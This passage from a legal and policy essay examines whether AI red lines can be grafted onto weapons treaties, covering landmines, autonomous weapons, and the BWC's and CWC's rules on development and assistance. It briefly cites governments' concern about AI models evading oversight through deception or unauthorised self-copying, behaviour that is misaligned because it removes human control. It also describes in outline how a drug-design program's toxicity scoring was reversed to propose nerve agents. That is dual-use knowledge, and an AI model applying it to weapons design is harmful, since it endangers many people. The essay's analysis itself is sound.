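Price had already studied how a weapons norm grew in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He asked why governments had singled out gas when other weapons killed and maimed as horribly, and he did not think that its cruelty or lack of military value could explain it. Part of the explanation was legal history. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such shells in service, so governments seemed to give up little by agreeing. The ban failed to prevent gas warfare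 in the First World War, but it had established gas as a separate kind of weapon whose use needed special justification, and later negotiators built on that. An ancient contempt for poison, as the weapon of people who could not win a fair fight, also contributed to the stigma.

Supporters of AI red lines can take some encouragement from this history. Governments can ban a weapon before they have it, and a ban that fails at first may still influence later law. But the delegates of 1899 were giving up something they did not yet have and did not much want, whereas governments and companies already have powerful AI models and want better ones.

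Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) offered a general theory in which a norm passes through three stages. First, a few committed people try to persuade governments to adopt it. If enough governments do, other states follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, provided they include those without which the norm would mean little.

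Finnemore and Sikkink argued that a new norm has a better chance if it fits existing norms, especially in law, where people argue from precedent. But they warned that the connection is often not obvious and that campaigners have to construct it. They also drew on research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who found that campaigns do well when they oppose bodily harm to vulnerable people and can show a short causal chain between the harm and whoever is responsible.

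Landmines met this last condition well. Farmers and children lost legs when they stepped on mines that armies had laid, sometimes years after the war had ended. Six non-governmental organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They could rely on existing moral principles, since the laws of war already required armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid unnecessary suffering. Campaigners argued that mines already violated the law because they explode no matter who steps on them, and that governments should say so explicitly. Price noted that this argument shifted the burden of proof to governments, which had to explain why they needed mines.

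The campaign against landmines also drew on the weapons bans. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994 that landmines belonged in the same legal and ethical category as chemical and biological weapons. The comparison was an attempt to extend the stigma of those weapons to landmines, and had nothing to do with how mines work. Campaigners on AI hope to extend the same stigma to AI when they cite the two bans.

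Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and in 1996 they agreed only to restrict mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They drafted it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the United States withdrew when it could not secure the exceptions it wanted.

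Finnemore and Sikkink counted about 60 states in favour of a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, close to the one-third of all states that they thought a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. More than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign, and none of them has joined since.

Grafting probably helped the landmine ban, because campaigners did not have to persuade governments that civilians deserve protection. Photographs of amputees, a determined Canadian government and a negotiation without vetoes also contributed. Mines were also fairly easy to give up. In a 1996 study endorsed by serving and retired officers, the ICRC questioned their military value. Trabucco concludes from such cases that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Advanced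 AI is much closer to being central than landmines were.

The Ottawa treaty defines a mine as a device designed to explode when a person is near or touches it, and a soldier or an inspector can usually recognise one by looking at it. A developer has to run tests to find out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and people may dispute the results. There are also more steps between a model and an attack. Someone trains the model, someone else asks it for help, and that person must then obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and carry out the attack. People can reasonably disagree about which of these steps to forbid.

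A ban that was successfully grafted onto an older norm can also lose support later. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their governments still accepted the duty to protect civilians, but no longer accepted that it required them to give up mines.

### Red lines with and without a treaty behind them

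If treaty backing makes an AI prohibition easier to accept, we would expect governments to have gone further on AI and weapons than on dangers that no treaty covers. The AI Seoul Summit statement allows a close comparison because the same ministers agreed to paragraphs on both kinds of danger on the same day. Paragraph 1.3 covers AI help with biological and chemical weapons and cites the conventions. Paragraph 1.4, which cites no treaty, says that "such severe risks" could also come from models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying themselves without permission.

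The conventions did not produce a stronger commitment on weapons than the ministers made on loss of control. The ministers accepted a paragraph on each, and neither contains a prohibition. The loss-of-control paragraph has no treaty behind it, but it is in one respect firmer. In it the ministers acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models" and mention working with developers on safeguards. On weapons they affirm that states should act consistently with law that already binds them. They did ask for more data on loss of control, which suggests that they found that danger less well established.

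For comparison, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty governs who or what may make that decision. The two rival powers gave up little by making this promise, since neither had announced any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

The same idea fared less well when other states took it up at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in late 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, although the United States had been willing to endorse human control, a closely related subject, in its dealings with China. A broader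 resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the hardest case for the idea that existing law makes a new rule easier to accept. Campaigners can appeal to the same duty to protect civilians that helped them on landmines, and some of the same people and organisations have been involved in both campaigns. Governments also have a forum for writing rules on particular weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* records that experts discussed a ban there in 2021, as a new protocol like those on incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Russia and other opponents prevented them from submitting a report.

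The talks went little better in November 2026, when the CCW's review conference extended them to 2028 despite wide support for negotiations. Instead of negotiating, experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

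*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the conference's text was weakened. Løvold's account is detailed, but he is not a neutral observer, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, members were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and members would instead "elaborate" an instrument, again by consensus.

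According to Løvold, one of the intermediate drafts provided that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Some states went further and maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough, while more than 100 wanted new law because the weapons posed entirely new problems, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

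A government can cite existing law as a reason to refuse a new rule, and this is easier when the proposal is close to what the law already requires. For example, a government that wanted to avoid a new commitment on AI and biological weapons could correctly say that the BWC already bans biological weapons. Campaigners against landmines met the same argument in the 1990s and overcame it by showing that armies were still laying mines and civilians were still being injured. Supporters of AI red lines have no comparable record of attacks to point to.

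The campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons appealed to much the same principles but had different outcomes, so the appeal alone can't account for the landmine treaty. But the landmine campaign also failed in the CCW, and succeeded only after it left. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may yet do the same, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Until they try, it will be hard to tell how much of their failure is due to the CCW's procedure and how much to the military value of the weapons.

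| Proposed red line | Law behind it | What governments had agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological or chemical weapons | BWC, CWC, Resolution 1540 | 27 states and the EU recognised a severe risk in Seoul; no prohibition |
| AI systems that evade human oversight | No weapons treaty | The same governments recognised a severe risk in Seoul; no prohibition |
| AI control of nuclear launch | No treaty on who takes the decision | A statement by the US and Chinese presidents; a UN committee resolution that the US and Russia opposed |
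| Weapons that select and attack targets without human control | The laws of war | Talks until 2028 on an instrument that may not be binding |

### Other reasons for the attention to weapons

The treaties may be one reason governments and companies pay special attention to the risk that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, but there are simpler reasons. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. Governments also have health agencies, intelligence services, export-control offices and defence laboratories that have worked on these weapons for decades, so officials have experts to consult. And companies can test for the danger, at least roughly, by asking a model difficult virology questions or by comparing how novices perform with and without its help, whereas tests for a hidden intention to deceive are much less mature.

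The influence of the treaties is difficult to separate from that of bureaucracy and fear of mass killing. The CWC requires every member to have a national authority to implement it, so part of the bureaucracy exists because of the treaty. Fear of mass killing also helped to produce the bans. If officials take AI help with nerve agents seriously, any of the three could be the cause.

A few cases help slightly to separate the influence of the treaties from that of practical reasons. Companies and governments usually group radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones, although no comparable convention bans them. Cyberattacks also appear beside weapons in company safety policies, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord of September 2026, although no arms treaty prohibits cyberweapons. Like biological and chemical weapons, these dangers could cause great harm, fall under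 well-staffed government agencies and have workable tests. This suggests that practical reasons are often enough to get a danger onto a list, but the treaties may still have made the place of biological and chemical weapons more secure.

Testimony from people who negotiated these texts would be the most direct evidence. No drafter of the Seoul statement appears to have explained publicly why it names the conventions, or whether any government would otherwise have refused to sign. The organisers of the Global Call say they left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They referred instead to losing meaningful human control, which policymakers found more concrete. The wording they chose to attract prominent signatories therefore concerned oversight, for which they had no weapons treaty to cite.

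Diplomats have been more candid about autonomous weapons, and have talked mostly about interests and speed. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who, in a UN debate in May 2023, acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, then said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country wanted binding rules, told reporters in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times. Their remarks suggest that a respected body of law does not by itself overcome a military power's reluctance, though neither man was discussing biological or chemical weapons.

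Britain's statement to the OPCW is more relevant because it concerns AI and comes from a meeting of CWC members. Britain said that the norm against chemical weapons was "under greater pressure than at any time since this Convention was signed", and listed AI among the causes. It asked for expertise and verification tools that keep up with the technology, in time for the 2028 Review Conference. It did not propose an AI prohibition, although the meeting would have been an obvious place to do so if governments regarded one as a natural extension of the CWC.

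## Does building a capable AI model count as developing a banned weapon?

An AI model could fall under the conventions in two ways. It could itself be a banned item, as a nerve-gas shell is, though very few models, if any, will be. Or it could be ordinary software that somebody trained as a step towards a banned germ, poison or device. Whether training a model counts as such a step depends on the builder's reasons and on the meaning of "develop", which neither treaty defines.

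### What does "develop" cover?

Neither convention names research among the acts it forbids, and the CWC lists it among its permitted purposes. The omission from the BWC was deliberate. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have bound states "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned items, and Britain had earlier proposed opening such research to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left the word out, according to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Lawyers may consult a treaty's drafting history when its wording is unclear, and this history suggests that the BWC does not forbid research as such, even research useful to a weapon maker.

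In *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Goldblat (1997) suggests that the convention may have omitted research because research on agents for civilian purposes is hard to tell apart from military research, whether defensive or offensive.

The *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* contains two of the standard explanations of "develop". It accompanies a proposed treaty from the Harvard Sussex Program that would make work on these weapons an international crime for individuals. Nicholas Sims, a British specialist on the BWC, wrote in 1985 that arms control treaties commonly ban development but not research. He explained this split on practical rather than technological grounds: negotiators can ban only what they have some hope of verifying, so they agree to treat research and development as separate. Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, in their 1994 commentary on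 the CWC, define development as "the preparation of the production of chemical weapons as distinct from permitted research". They would distinguish the two by the equipment and methods in use.

On Krutzsch and Trapp's reading, development can begin before any poison exists and can take place on a computer. A team that trains a model to predict which molecules are toxic is doing research. If the team then uses the model to choose a poison to fill a shell and plan how a factory would make it, the team is preparing production.

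The line is harder to find in biology. Goldblat points out that a country can develop warfare agents in a research laboratory and then produce them quickly in significant quantities. Leitenberg tried to separate offensive from defensive research in a 1970 study for SIPRI. He found that it was perhaps possible, but admitted that his reasoning was circular, because his conclusions depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. Judging a government's AI project by the government's reputation is circular in the same way.

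Governments have used the uncertainty about what counts as development. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, his directive confined future work to "research and development for defensive purposes" but allowed research into offensive aspects where defence required it. Leitenberg notes that the United States has since treated even building a single munition as permissible if the aim is to test defences. He adds that diplomats have never accepted a precise boundary between research and development.

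Review Conferences could have defined the point at which an experiment turns into development, but none of the following readings does so. The 1996 conference reaffirmed the ban on use, according to the NTI (Nuclear Threat Initiative), an American non-profit. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) records that the conference also confirmed that the ban extends to applications of genome studies and genetic engineering. Review Conferences have also declared that open-air experiments with harmful germs are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification.

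AI may make that point harder to see. Krutzsch and Trapp's test relies on equipment and methods, and preparing to produce a weapon used to require some that were distinctive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, says that AI tools already help chemists plan how to make a compound, and that more laboratories are becoming automated and open to remote use. The group expects this to alter the traditional signs of work on chemical weapons, because such work will depend less on skilled people. A laboratory that designs, makes and tests molecules in one automated cycle could also move from permitted research to preparing for production with no visible change in its equipment.

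### Can a model be a weapon, or equipment for one?

Article I of the BWC bans two groups of objects. The first is germs and toxins, and a model is neither. The second is weapons, delivery systems and other equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" with a hostile aim. A general model might count as equipment in a loose sense, but nobody designed it to use a germ. A sprayer or a bomblet uses an agent by releasing it at a target, but a model that helps a scientist design an agent doesn't use it.

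Governments have disagreed about how strict the word "designed" is. When Switzerland ratified the BWC, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items the phrase covers. The United States objected, saying that the ban covers items whose design shows either that they were intended to be capable of the prohibited use or that they could have no other use. Goldblat remarks that few weapons or pieces of equipment would meet those criteria. A chatbot that drafts emails and explains tax forms has other uses, so under the US reading it would be banned only if its developer had intended it to be capable of releasing germs.

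The CWC is narrower still, because it covers only equipment "specifically designed" for direct use with chemical munitions. A model that answers chemistry questions has no direct connection with firing a shell. The convention's separate rules on production facilities don't cover models either, because they concern equipment that the dangerous chemical would flow through.

A program written to steer a drone and open its tanks at the right height to spread anthrax would be part of equipment designed to use a biological agent, which the BWC bans. It would be odd to treat the tanks as banned equipment but not the program that operates them. The BWC would cover the program because of its narrow hostile function, whether or not it contained AI, and would not cover a far more capable general model that lacked that function.

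Borkar and colleagues want to add "digital systems, computer code" to the BWC's definition of a weapon. Their proposal implies that the present wording doesn't clearly cover software, but an entry by three scholars in a policy competition is only modest evidence of what the law is. They are mainly worried about cyberattacks, such as a hacker altering an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machine prints the code for a toxin. They think the current framework misses such attacks because they are digital in origin. But the toxin itself seems to be covered, since Article I applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The amendment would make little difference to chatbots, because it would still apply only to code designed "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

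Member states have struggled to agree on the scope of Article I of the BWC even for living things. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on its fields from an aircraft. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) recounts that Denmark and the Netherlands held in the meetings that followed that the BWC does not cover insects. A government would have a harder time arguing that Article I covers a language model.

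### Three cases, from a weapons programme to a medical tool

An AI model is hardly ever a banned object itself, but the people who build or use it may be developing one. Under the general purpose criterion, whether they are depends on their purpose.

| Case | Actor | Purpose | Object | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside a weapons programme | A member state | Hostile | The germ, chemical or device that the programme is designing | Banned development, once the work is directed at making a weapon |
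| General chatbot | A private company | Ordinary commercial use | The chatbot; no agent or weapon | Not development |
| Biological design tool | A university or drug company | Medical | The tool, and any organism a laboratory makes from its designs | Lawful, if the type and quantity of any organism fit the medical purpose |
| Drug-discovery experiment of 2021 | A drug-discovery company and its co-authors | To warn of misuse | A computer file of molecular structures | Lawful on the most likely reading |

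If a military laboratory trains a model on its own test data and uses it to pick a hardier strain of a germ for a warhead, the state is developing a biological weapon. It breaches Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention even before the laboratory has grown anything. In law, the model is a tool of development, like a wind tunnel in a missile programme. The state would also be in breach if its scientists had used a commercial chatbot for the same purpose.

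The breach would be hard to prove. The government could say that its model predicts what an enemy might make, so that doctors can prepare vaccines. That could be true, because, as Borkar and colleagues observe, the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen could also create it. Outsiders would have to look for other evidence. In 1993 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published a list of signs of a biological weapons programme, which Leitenberg reproduces. It includes troops trained to use the weapons, secret laboratories, unexplained stocks of vaccine, fermenters larger than 50 litres and equipment for studying how germs behave in the air. Most of these signs come from growing, testing or using a weapon, or from protecting people against it, so a programme that was still designing germs on a computer would show few of them.

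The general chatbot is legally the easiest case, though it worries supporters of red lines most. A company that wants to sell a model to offices and students trains it on a vast range of text, and the model picks up a good deal of virology. The company has no germ, no munition and no hostile purpose, so even a state that did the same would not be developing a weapon.

A company is not developing a banned weapon merely because its own tests show that its model could give a novice real help with a pathogen. Knowing that a stranger may misuse a product is different from making it for that misuse. Firms that sell fermenters know that a customer could use one to grow anthrax, but they do not make fermenters for that purpose. The tests are also lawful, because their purpose is protective. Testers ask the model for dangerous information to find out what it should refuse. The company's position would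 change if it adapted the model for a customer who it knew wanted a weapon. The law on assistance, which the next section covers, would then matter as well.

Biological design tools are models that work with the sequences and structures of living things instead of text. A medical research group might build one to design viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. Training the model is peaceful research. If the laboratory then makes one of the viruses, it holds a biological agent, and Article I requires the agent's type and quantity to fit the medical purpose. If a state's weapons scientists later obtain the tool and use it to design agents that cause human disease, they are developing a weapon, but their work does not make the medical researchers weapon developers.

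A tool built for protection can still be dangerous. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data*, a 2021 paper, presents models that predict from a genetic sequence whether a virus can infect people. They could help companies screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Critics had warned that tools of this kind might also help someone design a pathogen to cause maximal harm. The researchers took this concern seriously but replied that their models could not do that, since the sequences the models scored highest were meaningless repetitions. This is a good answer about safety, but the BWC did not require it, because the group's purpose was peaceful whatever the models could do.

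### The drug-discovery experiment of 2021

The best-known test of these distinctions began in 2021, when the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to a conference. The company is a small North Carolina firm that uses AI to look for new medicines. The laboratory holds the conference every two years to discuss scientific trends that might threaten security. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the series, reports that speakers often feel encouraged to consider beforehand how others might misuse their work.

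The company had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For the conference, its researchers reversed this part of the scoring so that the program favoured molecules it predicted to be toxic. In under six hours, on the company's server, it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX, which the researchers had not given the program as an example. Others were new, and the program predicted that some of these would be more toxic than VX.

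Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. Ekins later presented the article in slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The article describes a thought experiment that turned into "a computational proof". The researchers did not make any of the molecules, check whether they could be made, or work out how to make them.

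The experiment proved less than some headlines suggested. Urbina told Chemistry World that the predictions would include false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer research, says the team showed how easily someone can redirect a design program, but not how toxic the new molecules really are. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical agents when the world already has plenty of them.

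The quality of the predictions does not decide whether the experiment was lawful. If they were poor, the danger was smaller, but a programme that relies on poor predictions to develop weapons is still a weapons programme. Two other points matter more.

One strong point in the researchers' favour is that no toxic chemical existed. The CWC defines a chemical weapon as a physical thing, and a structure in a computer file only describes one. But this does not settle the matter, because development can begin before there is any chemical. If a state's weapons laboratory had run the same program for the same six hours to find a new filling for its shells, the run could well have been part of developing a chemical weapon, even though the output file might have been identical.

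The other point is purpose, and here the warning does count. The CWC permits "research" and "other peaceful purposes", as well as purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals. Telling chemical defence specialists about a new danger easily fits the first two and arguably the third. The researchers' later actions also fit their stated aim. They withheld the operational details, published a peer-reviewed article and briefed the White House science office, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" to drug-discovery companies. Most importantly, nobody prepared to produce anything, and Krutzsch and Trapp thought development meant preparing for production.

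The experiment was therefore most likely lawful, in large part because its purpose was to warn. With real chemicals, the CWC also requires that the types and quantities fit the purpose, and it places special limits on the poisons in Schedule 1. A company that made a batch of VX to give the same warning would have run into those limits, however sincere its motive. Neither rule applies to a computer file, so the treaty did not limit how many structures the experiment could list, even though a dozen might have made the point as well as 40,000 did.

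The four researchers had more doubts about the ethics of their work than a lawyer would need to have about its legality. They wrote that they had crossed "a grey moral boundary" and that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

### Is purpose the right test?

The cases leave a gap. A company could train a model for ordinary use that turns out to be very good at designing pathogens, and thieves could copy it and pass it to a terrorist group. Nobody would be developing a biological weapon until the group started work on one, so the BWC's definition would not apply before then, even though training the model may have been the most important step towards the attack.

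Some specialists see the focus on purpose as the BWC's greatest strength. Bijl and colleagues call its definition "future-proof" because it does not depend on technique. Diplomats wrote it in 1972, before modern gene editing, but it covers a germ edited to kill people, as well as one designed by AI for that purpose. A list of forbidden techniques would have been out of date within a few years and might have banned methods that doctors now rely on.

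They go further and include language models that lower the barriers to making a weapon among the threats the BWC can address, but their argument doesn't support this. They say such threats still involve biological agents, which count as weapons if someone uses them with hostile intent. That brings the agent under the treaty, but not the model that helped someone make it.

Bijl and colleagues accept that hostile intent is very hard to prove and propose inferring it from conduct. Assessors would grade a biological laboratory from one to four on technical risk, management, negligence and openness. A laboratory in the worst tier, with no safety plan and no explanation for its stocks, might face an investigation even without proof that it meant harm. States could adapt this idea to AI by asking whether a developer had chosen training data on spreading germs through the air, hidden a project from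 its own safety staff, or built a model for a customer with no medical work. The OPCW's advisers likewise recommend that the organisation develop indicators of possible AI misuse and share them with member states. Such evidence can help expose a hidden purpose, but it would not flag an honest company that had built a dangerous model.

Lena Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, raises a different objection to the purpose test. Article I bans only agents that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, so a state can find some justification, however minor, for almost anything it holds. She argues for reading the article in light of the biosafety rules states have adopted since. Her worry is a little overstated, because the article also requires the quantity to be justified, and states must interpret treaties in good faith. The problem is more serious for AI, because a general model always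 has thousands of peaceful justifications.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, define the weaponization of AI as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to do so. By this definition, a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer says it is for. They include capability because intent is difficult to prove and waiting for it would not prevent an attack. Borkar and colleagues similarly propose basing oversight on a technology's potential to cause disruption.

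Gupta and Reddie's definition closes the gap, but it would treat a medical group's design tool and a weapons laboratory's copy of it as the same thing, even though the difference between them separates lawful science from a crime under the conventions. They propose the definition for future American policy and do not claim that the BWC already contains it. A later section discusses whether a rule based on capability would be wise. As a reading of "develop", it would contradict the BWC's text, which lets states keep even the most dangerous germs for peaceful work.

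The OPCW's advisers warn that people can use AI tools "intentionally or unintentionally in ways that undermine the Convention", through malice, ignorance or too much trust in automated results. They do not say whether unintentional misuse would breach the treaty.

States have tolerated the same gap in microbiology for decades. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a research laboratory in her building. The virus was among the most dangerous known, but it was not a biological weapon because the laboratory was studying it for peaceful purposes. The British authorities prosecuted the university under workplace safety law, and a court acquitted it.

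## Does an AI system's help to a weapon maker count as forbidden assistance?

Both conventions forbid assistance as well as the weapons themselves. A company whose chatbot explains how to make nerve gas has certainly given help, but in most cases that would not put any state in breach of the assistance clauses. A breach also depends on who gives the help, who receives it and probably what the giver knows.

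### The two clauses compared

| | BWC, Article III | CWC, Article I(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | To assist, encourage or induce "in any way" | The same |
| Who receives the help | "any State, group of States or international organizations" | "anyone" |
| What the help is for | Manufacturing or otherwise acquiring the banned items | "any activity prohibited to a State Party" |
| Knowledge or intent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

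Because both clauses include the words "in any way", it is hard to argue that advice or data can never be assistance. In their commentary on the CWC, Krutzsch and Trapp counted know-how as assistance, alongside materials and money, if it went to someone resolved to do what the treaty bans.

The CWC's phrase "prohibited to a State Party" describes the activity, not the person who carries it out. A terrorist is not a party to any treaty, but a member state may not make sarin to kill people, so helping a terrorist make it for that purpose falls within the clause.

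The BWC clause reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* omits help with development, the stage at which a weapons scientist might find AI most useful. If a foreign government laboratory asked a model how to make a strain resist antibiotics, a strict reader could call the model's answer help with development and therefore lawful. That argument would be weak once the laboratory began production, because help with designing a germ is usually also help with making it.

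Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans transfers to any recipient, but only of the germs, toxins, weapons and equipment covered by Article I. A chatbot's answer is none of these, so advice from an AI system could fall only under the article's ban on assistance, which does not mention private persons.

### Does the BWC clause reach private persons?

BWC members have tried to close this gap by agreeing on how to interpret the treaty. A United Nations committee paper from the 2011 Review Conference proposed that the conference reaffirm that Article III is broad enough to cover every recipient, whether international, national or "sub-national". Sub-national recipients would include companies, armed groups and individuals.

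The last Review Conference to agree on an interpretation of the articles met in 2016. Britain's minister for Europe and the Americas, Duncan (2017), told Parliament that member states had agreed a final declaration and "expressed views on its articles". The 2022 conference's committee met eleven times without reaching consensus, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) records that on the last day the president announced that the conference had dropped both the review of the articles and the solemn declaration that normally accompanies it.

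The 2011 wording may not help much with AI, because "recipient" is the word Article III uses for transfers. In an earlier declaration, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document*, members treated the bans on transfers and assistance separately. They welcomed new members' statements that they had transferred nothing "to any recipient whatsoever" and had not assisted any state or group of states. A 2025 United Nations document also links the phrase to "direct and indirect transfers", which governments are supposed to control through export rules.

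In its final document, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2011 conference noted the value of national measures to "prevent anyone from developing, producing, stockpiling" biological agents for non-peaceful purposes. The word "anyone" appears there in a passage about Article IV, which covers what governments must do at home, and not about the ban on assistance.

The broad reading is still possible, because the 2011 paper refers to Article III as a whole and a person who receives advice is a recipient in the ordinary sense. The narrower reading fits the treaty better, because the negotiators wrote "any recipient whatsoever" for transfers but, in the same sentence, listed only states and organisations for assistance. A later section covers how much weight an agreed reading carries against the text.

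### When does a state assist?

A state breaches an assistance clause only if the state itself has acted, the act helped somebody the clause covers, and the help was for something the treaty bans. Most lawyers would add that the state must have known what it was helping with. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, addressed several of these questions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. International courts regularly rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

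Articles 4 to 11 determine when conduct counts as the state's own. Under Article 4, ministries, armies and other state organs act for the state. Under Article 5, so do bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison. Article 6 covers officials on loan from another state. Under Article 7, organs and empowered bodies still act for the state when they exceed their instructions, provided they act in an official capacity.

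Article 8 matters most for AI companies. It treats private conduct as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The remaining articles cover people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, rebels who become the government, and conduct that a government later adopts as its own, as Iran's leaders did after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

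Courts have set a high standard for control. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. It still declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American conduct, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. According to the ILC's commentary, owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. A developer that merely sells software to the defence ministry, or complies with safety regulations, is even further from acting for the state.

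Under the ILC's commentary on Article 16, the help must have contributed significantly to the wrongful act, but it need not have been essential. This differs from uplift, which compares the AI system with the other means available. A getaway driver assists a bank robbery even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. Similarly, a chatbot that guides somebody through a difficult purification step may contribute significantly even if a patient chemist could have found the method in a library, but a general fact from a school textbook would contribute very little.

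#### Lessons from landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 repeats the CWC's assistance clause almost word for word, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 has a very similar clause that omits "in any way". Governments and scholars have argued about these clauses mainly because member states' soldiers serve alongside forces from the United States, which has joined neither treaty.

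Australia defined "assist" narrowly when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty, declaring that it meant "actual and direct physical participation" in a banned activity. A chatbot could never meet that test, since it only supplies information. Bonnie Docherty, a legal scholar at Harvard who also works for Human Rights Watch, reads the assistance clause in the Convention on Cluster Munitions much more broadly. She argues that it covers letting another state store the weapons in one's territory or move them across it, and investing in companies that make them.

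Article 21 of the cluster munition treaty gives some support to the broad view, because it allows members to take part in joint operations with states that might use the weapons. The treaty would hardly need this exception if assistance meant only physical participation. New Zealand has even made it a crime to invest in cluster munitions, but only if the investor intends the money for their development or production or knows it will be used for that. A law can therefore define assistance broadly and still strictly require knowledge, and this is probably the best way to read the CWC clause too.

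#### What must the state know?

Under Article 16 of the ILC's text, a state that helps another state break international law is responsible if it acts with "knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. The rule doesn't apply to help for terrorists, because it concerns only wrongdoing by states. But it is the best available guide to points the assistance clauses don't cover.

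The ILC's commentary is stricter than the article, because it requires the helping state to have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. Harriet Moynihan, in a 2016 study for the British institute Chatham House, argued that this requirement is too strict if it means the helper must want the result. She considers it enough that the state knows, or is virtually certain, that the recipient will use the help unlawfully. She would also hold a state responsible if it deliberately avoided learning the truth despite credible evidence.

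The International Court of Justice applied a demanding standard for complicity in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces for years, but the Court did not find it complicit because the evidence did not show that the authorities in Belgrade supplied aid while clearly aware that genocide was about to begin or was under way. The Court did find that Serbia had failed in its separate duty to prevent genocide.

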